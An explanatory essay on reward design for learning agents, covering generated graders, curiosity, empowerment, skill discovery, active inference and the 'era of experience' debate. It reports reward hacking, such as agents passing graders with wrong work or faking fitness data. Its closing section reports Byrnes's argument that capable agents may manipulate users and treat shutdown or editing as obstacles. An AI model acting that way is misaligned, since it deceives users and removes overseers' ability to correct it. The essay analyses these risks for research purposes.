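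Zhang, Bai and colleagues studied whether AI agents can write the graders. Their system, Veritas, gives a coding agent three things. The first is a list of the evidence that will be available to the grader, so that the coding agent doesn't write checks that depend on anything else. The second is a library of professional rules for requirements that the task leaves unstated, such as asking a customer to confirm before issuing a refund. The third is a set of nine general principles, which include accepting correct work in an unexpected form and rejecting an agent that merely claims success.

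They compared the resulting graders with official ones after removing official verdicts that failed a set of checks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Tasks | Best of seven ordinary coding agents | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Fixing code | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Command-line work | 0.39 | 0.47 |
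| Scientific computing | 0.47 | 0.55 |

If half of the attempts deserve to pass and the grader passes half, a kappa of 0.79 means agreement on about 89% of attempts, and 0.47 means about 73%. Generated graders are therefore fairly good for customer service and code but still poor for the other two. The ordinary agents often failed to produce a working grader for the command-line tasks.

When the generated graders did run, most of their errors were rejections of correct work, which are usually safer in training than acceptances of wrong work. But the attempts in this comparison were mainly reference solutions, empty attempts, and versions that the researchers had cut short or damaged. None came from an agent trained against the new grader, so the agreement scores don't measure how many systematic ways such an agent would find to pass with wrong work.

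## Agents designed to need less preparation

Systems that generate tasks and graders automate the preparation. Other methods try to remove some of it, and most of them replace the task reward with an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience.

### Curiosity

Curiosity methods reward the agent for reaching situations that it predicts badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the formula

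reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current observation and aₜ is the action. The network φ compresses an observation into a list of numbers, and the learned model f predicts that list for the next observation. Because f trains on everything the agent observes, the reward for a familiar event shrinks. The corridor robot would earn some reward for entering each new cell, long before it found the goal.

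Burda and colleagues trained agents this way in 54 environments and used the game scores only to evaluate them. The agents scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games and discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the exit, agents trained on that reward alone never found the exit, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

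The researchers also hid the signal that an episode had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, the curious agents still learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to a starting area they could already predict.

In a few games, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often works in games because their designers lead players from one new thing to the next. Warehouses aren't designed that way. The engineer must also choose φ, and one choice, raw pixels, worked badly in every environment. If the agent has a particular job to do, someone must still supply a reward for that job.

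Curiosity has a well-known failure called the noisy-television problem. Suppose a screen shows one pixel that is randomly 0 or 1. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches, while the error for a blank wall falls to 0. The agent therefore gets the most reward by watching the screen, which *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes as reward hacking. When Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze, learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the exit consistently.

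Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured how noise harms curiosity-driven learning. Their agent gathered data for a world model in a grid where half the cells always show the same pattern and the other half show fresh noise. On the predictable half, the model's final error was 7.11 with curiosity and 2.35 with random actions. Rewarding the drop in error after each update, an idea from 1991, gave 2.94, because one noisy observation is a poor measure of progress. Their method trains a second network to estimate the error that learning cannot remove, and subtracts that estimate from the reward. This lowered the final error to 1.86. They tested it only in this small grid, where random movement easily reaches the predictable half.

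### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards the agent for being where its actions have the most influence over what it will observe. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of owning a corkscrew, which most people would prefer even with no bottle to open. Formally, empowerment is a channel capacity, the most information that a communication line can carry. The line here runs from the agent's actions A to the resulting state S′:

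empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how much of that variety remains once the action is known. A screen of pure noise adds equally to both terms, so it adds nothing to empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that empowerment depends on the state, the available actions and the environment's dynamics. The agent's policy doesn't affect it, because the formula uses the action probabilities that give the highest value.

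*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains that empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach when each action has only one possible outcome. One example is a 3 × 3 grid where the agent can stay put or move in four directions, and walking into a wall leaves it where it is.

| Position | Cells reachable in 1 step | Empowerment | Cells reachable in 2 steps | Empowerment |
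|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Middle of an edge | 4 | 2.00 bits | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment therefore moves to the centre. In the five-cell corridor, it would avoid the goal because reaching it ends the episode. No action has any effect after that, so the goal's empowerment is log 1 = 0. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death, which makes the measure useful for survival, but it cannot replace a task.

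Empowerment removes the reward function but needs a world model, because the agent has to predict the results of its actions. The designer also chooses how far ahead the agent looks. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) used five steps in a grid of four rooms, so that the agent would consider entering other rooms. With nine actions per cell, five steps allow up to 59,049 action sequences. The designer also decides which observations count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice as a "sensor" that selects parts of the future state.

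### Skill discovery

Skill discovery removes the list of behaviours that a designer would otherwise have to specify and reward one by one. At the start of an attempt, the program draws a random label z and gives it to the policy. A classifier then tries to guess the label from the states the agent visits, and the agent receives

reward = log(classifier's probability for z / probability of drawing z)

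With four equally likely labels, the reward is ln(0.9/0.25) ≈ 1.28 when the classifier assigns the right label a probability of 0.9, and 0 when it assigns 0.25, the probability of guessing correctly by chance. The agent gets more reward by behaving differently for each label, for instance by walking to a different corner of the grid. The labels have no meaning in advance, so someone still has to find out which skill is useful for what.

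Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, used skills to estimate empowerment in environments too large to calculate it exactly. A state has high empowerment if the agent can carry out many distinguishable skills from it. A second policy learns to seek out such states. In Crafter, a survival game, their agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear, without a reward for either.

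However, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. This gives the agent a reason to gather materials, so the choice of variables supplies some of the information that a reward function would. If they had included health, deliberately losing it would also have counted as a useful skill. In another environment, where a simulated ant can kick a ball, they measured empowerment over all 42 variables in one version and over only the ball's position in another.

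### Preferred observations in active inference

Active inference is a theory of brains and behaviour developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. It replaces the reward with a probability distribution over observations, in which the preferred ones have high probability. In one common version, the agent chooses the plan with the lowest value of

KL(predicted observations ‖ preferred observations) + ambiguity

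The first term is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. The second is the uncertainty about the observations that would remain even if the agent knew the true state, so the agent avoids relying on bad sensors.

Someone still has to specify the preferences. Suppose a designer gives a heating robot a preference of 90% for "warm" and 10% for "cold". A sceptic can take the logarithms of these preferences and treat them as rewards of −0.11 for warm and −2.30 for cold. Exponentiating any ordinary table of rewards and rescaling the results to sum to 1 likewise gives a preference distribution. On this view, a designer who specifies preferences supplies the same information as one who specifies rewards, and can make the same mistakes.

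The best argument for a real difference is that the two robots can behave differently. A robot that maximises those rewards keeps the room warm all the time. With a perfect thermometer, the active inference robot gives a score of 0 to a plan that makes the room warm with 90% probability and 0.11 to one that makes it warm for certain, and it chooses the plan with the lower score. Preferring a gamble to both of its possible outcomes violates the independence condition behind the reward hypothesis, so no reward for individual observations can reproduce that preference. The formula also includes a value for gaining information, whereas many reinforcement learning agents need a separate exploration bonus.

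Active inference can express preferences that an ordinary reward can't, but the designer must still decide what is good. Its treatment of information may also help agents handle noisy observations. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) derives a form of curiosity from the same theory. The agent is rewarded for changes in its beliefs about the hidden state, and random pixels should barely affect those beliefs.

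### The best reward for a limited learner

Designers usually try to make the training reward match their objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward would actually serve the objective best. They start with a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole history h, and a range of environments. The optimal reward for a given agent is

r\* = the reward function r with the highest average F(h) when the agent learns from r

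They compare this to evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but gives them hunger, pain and curiosity to learn from.

Their first experiment introduced the Hungry Thirsty grid world that Booth and colleagues later used, with the number of steps without hunger as the fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions on a Q-learning agent that lived for 75,000 steps, with food and water in randomly chosen corners. The best one was:

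| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

Drinking doesn't count toward fitness, but this reward is 0.04 lower for a hungry agent if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, probably because the agent then benefits immediately from drinking and doesn't have to discover first that it can't eat while thirsty. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that agents didn't eat often enough.

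In their second experiment, food was in closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave hungry agents slightly more reward for opening a box than for being in other hungry states. Agents therefore practised on empty boxes, which an observer might have called play, and were ready when the food arrived.

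An agent with unlimited time and computing power would do best with the fitness function itself as its reward. A different reward can help because the agent is limited, a point Sorg, Singh and Lewis develop further in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. So the best reward also depends on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues treat that dependence as overfitting, but it does no harm if the designer keeps the fitness function fixed and judges every agent by it.

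With this method, designers don't have to write the training reward by hand, but they still supply the fitness function, the environments and the set of candidate rewards. Running each of the 3,240 candidates for a single lifetime takes 243 million steps, which is one reason to have language models propose candidates instead.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search and optimisation in 1997, rules out an agent that needs no assumptions. Suppose three levers each give a reward of either 0 or 1, and all eight combinations are equally likely. An agent pulls the first lever and wins. Four combinations remain, and the second lever wins in exactly two of them, so the first win carries no information about the second lever. Every rule for choosing the next untried lever therefore finds the same number of winning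 levers on average. The theorem shows that, for any finite set of options, all methods that never retry an option perform equally well when averaged over all possible assignments of rewards.

Reinforcement learning agents can retry options, but the benefit depends on whether past payoffs predict future ones. Over two pulls, an agent that repeats a winning lever and abandons a losing one averages 1.25 if each lever keeps paying the same amount, while one that always tries a new lever averages 1. If every sequence of payoffs is equally likely, the first agent also averages 1.

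The theorem shows that an agent needs some assumption that fits its environment, but not that each task needs its own preparation. Real tasks are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Most ways to assign payoffs to a large grid look like random noise, whereas in the physical world nearby places tend to be similar and objects tend to stay where someone left them. A few general assumptions can therefore help with many tasks. Dreamer, for example, used the same settings for more than 150. The theorem also doesn't determine how much a designer must write down, since the assumptions can come from data instead of a person.

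### The dispute over the "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect the most capable agents to learn mainly from their own actions and much less from human data. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver argued that giving AI what people already know does not settle how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that an expert who scores a plan before anyone tries it can't reward a good idea that the expert fails to recognise. They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions. Someone who has eaten a cake, for example, provides better evidence of its quality than an expert who has only read the recipe. Designers could base a language tutor's rewards on students' exam results, and base rewards in a search for stronger alloys on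 results from a materials simulator. Silver and Sutton also cite AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more using a proof checker.

No single measurement captures everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network as the reward function. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward for the agent to optimise. An outer process then adjusts the combination to increase the satisfaction the user reports, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of practice. If the reward is wrong, people can correct it gradually, much as they revise the goals they set for each other.

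In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but objects that nobody knows what reward function to give it. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction would reward the agent for manipulating or coercing the user. Byrnes argues that adjusting the mixture of rewards doesn't help if every available mixture leads a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible.

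Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today. When the CoastRunners boat circles the lagoon, engineers can change the reward and train it again. But an agent that plans well enough will treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle, and may behave well until the engineers can no longer intervene. Such an agent also chooses plans using learned estimates of future reward, which may be wrong in new situations, and correcting them after a harmful plan has succeeded may be too late.

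Silver and Sutton's best answer is that an agent can respond to signs of distress long before the damage becomes large. They add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow self-improvement. They acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents run autonomously for long periods, and that their approach does not guarantee perfect alignment.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about what is currently known. Silver and Sutton describe where the reward's inputs could come from, but they only sketch the function that combines them, which is the hard part. Byrnes's claim that every such function would fail is less secure, because it rests on examples of bad rewards rather than a proof covering all combinations. Byrnes also thinks a safe reward function probably exists, since people can be both capable and kind, but nobody yet knows how the brain's reward system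 produces kindness.
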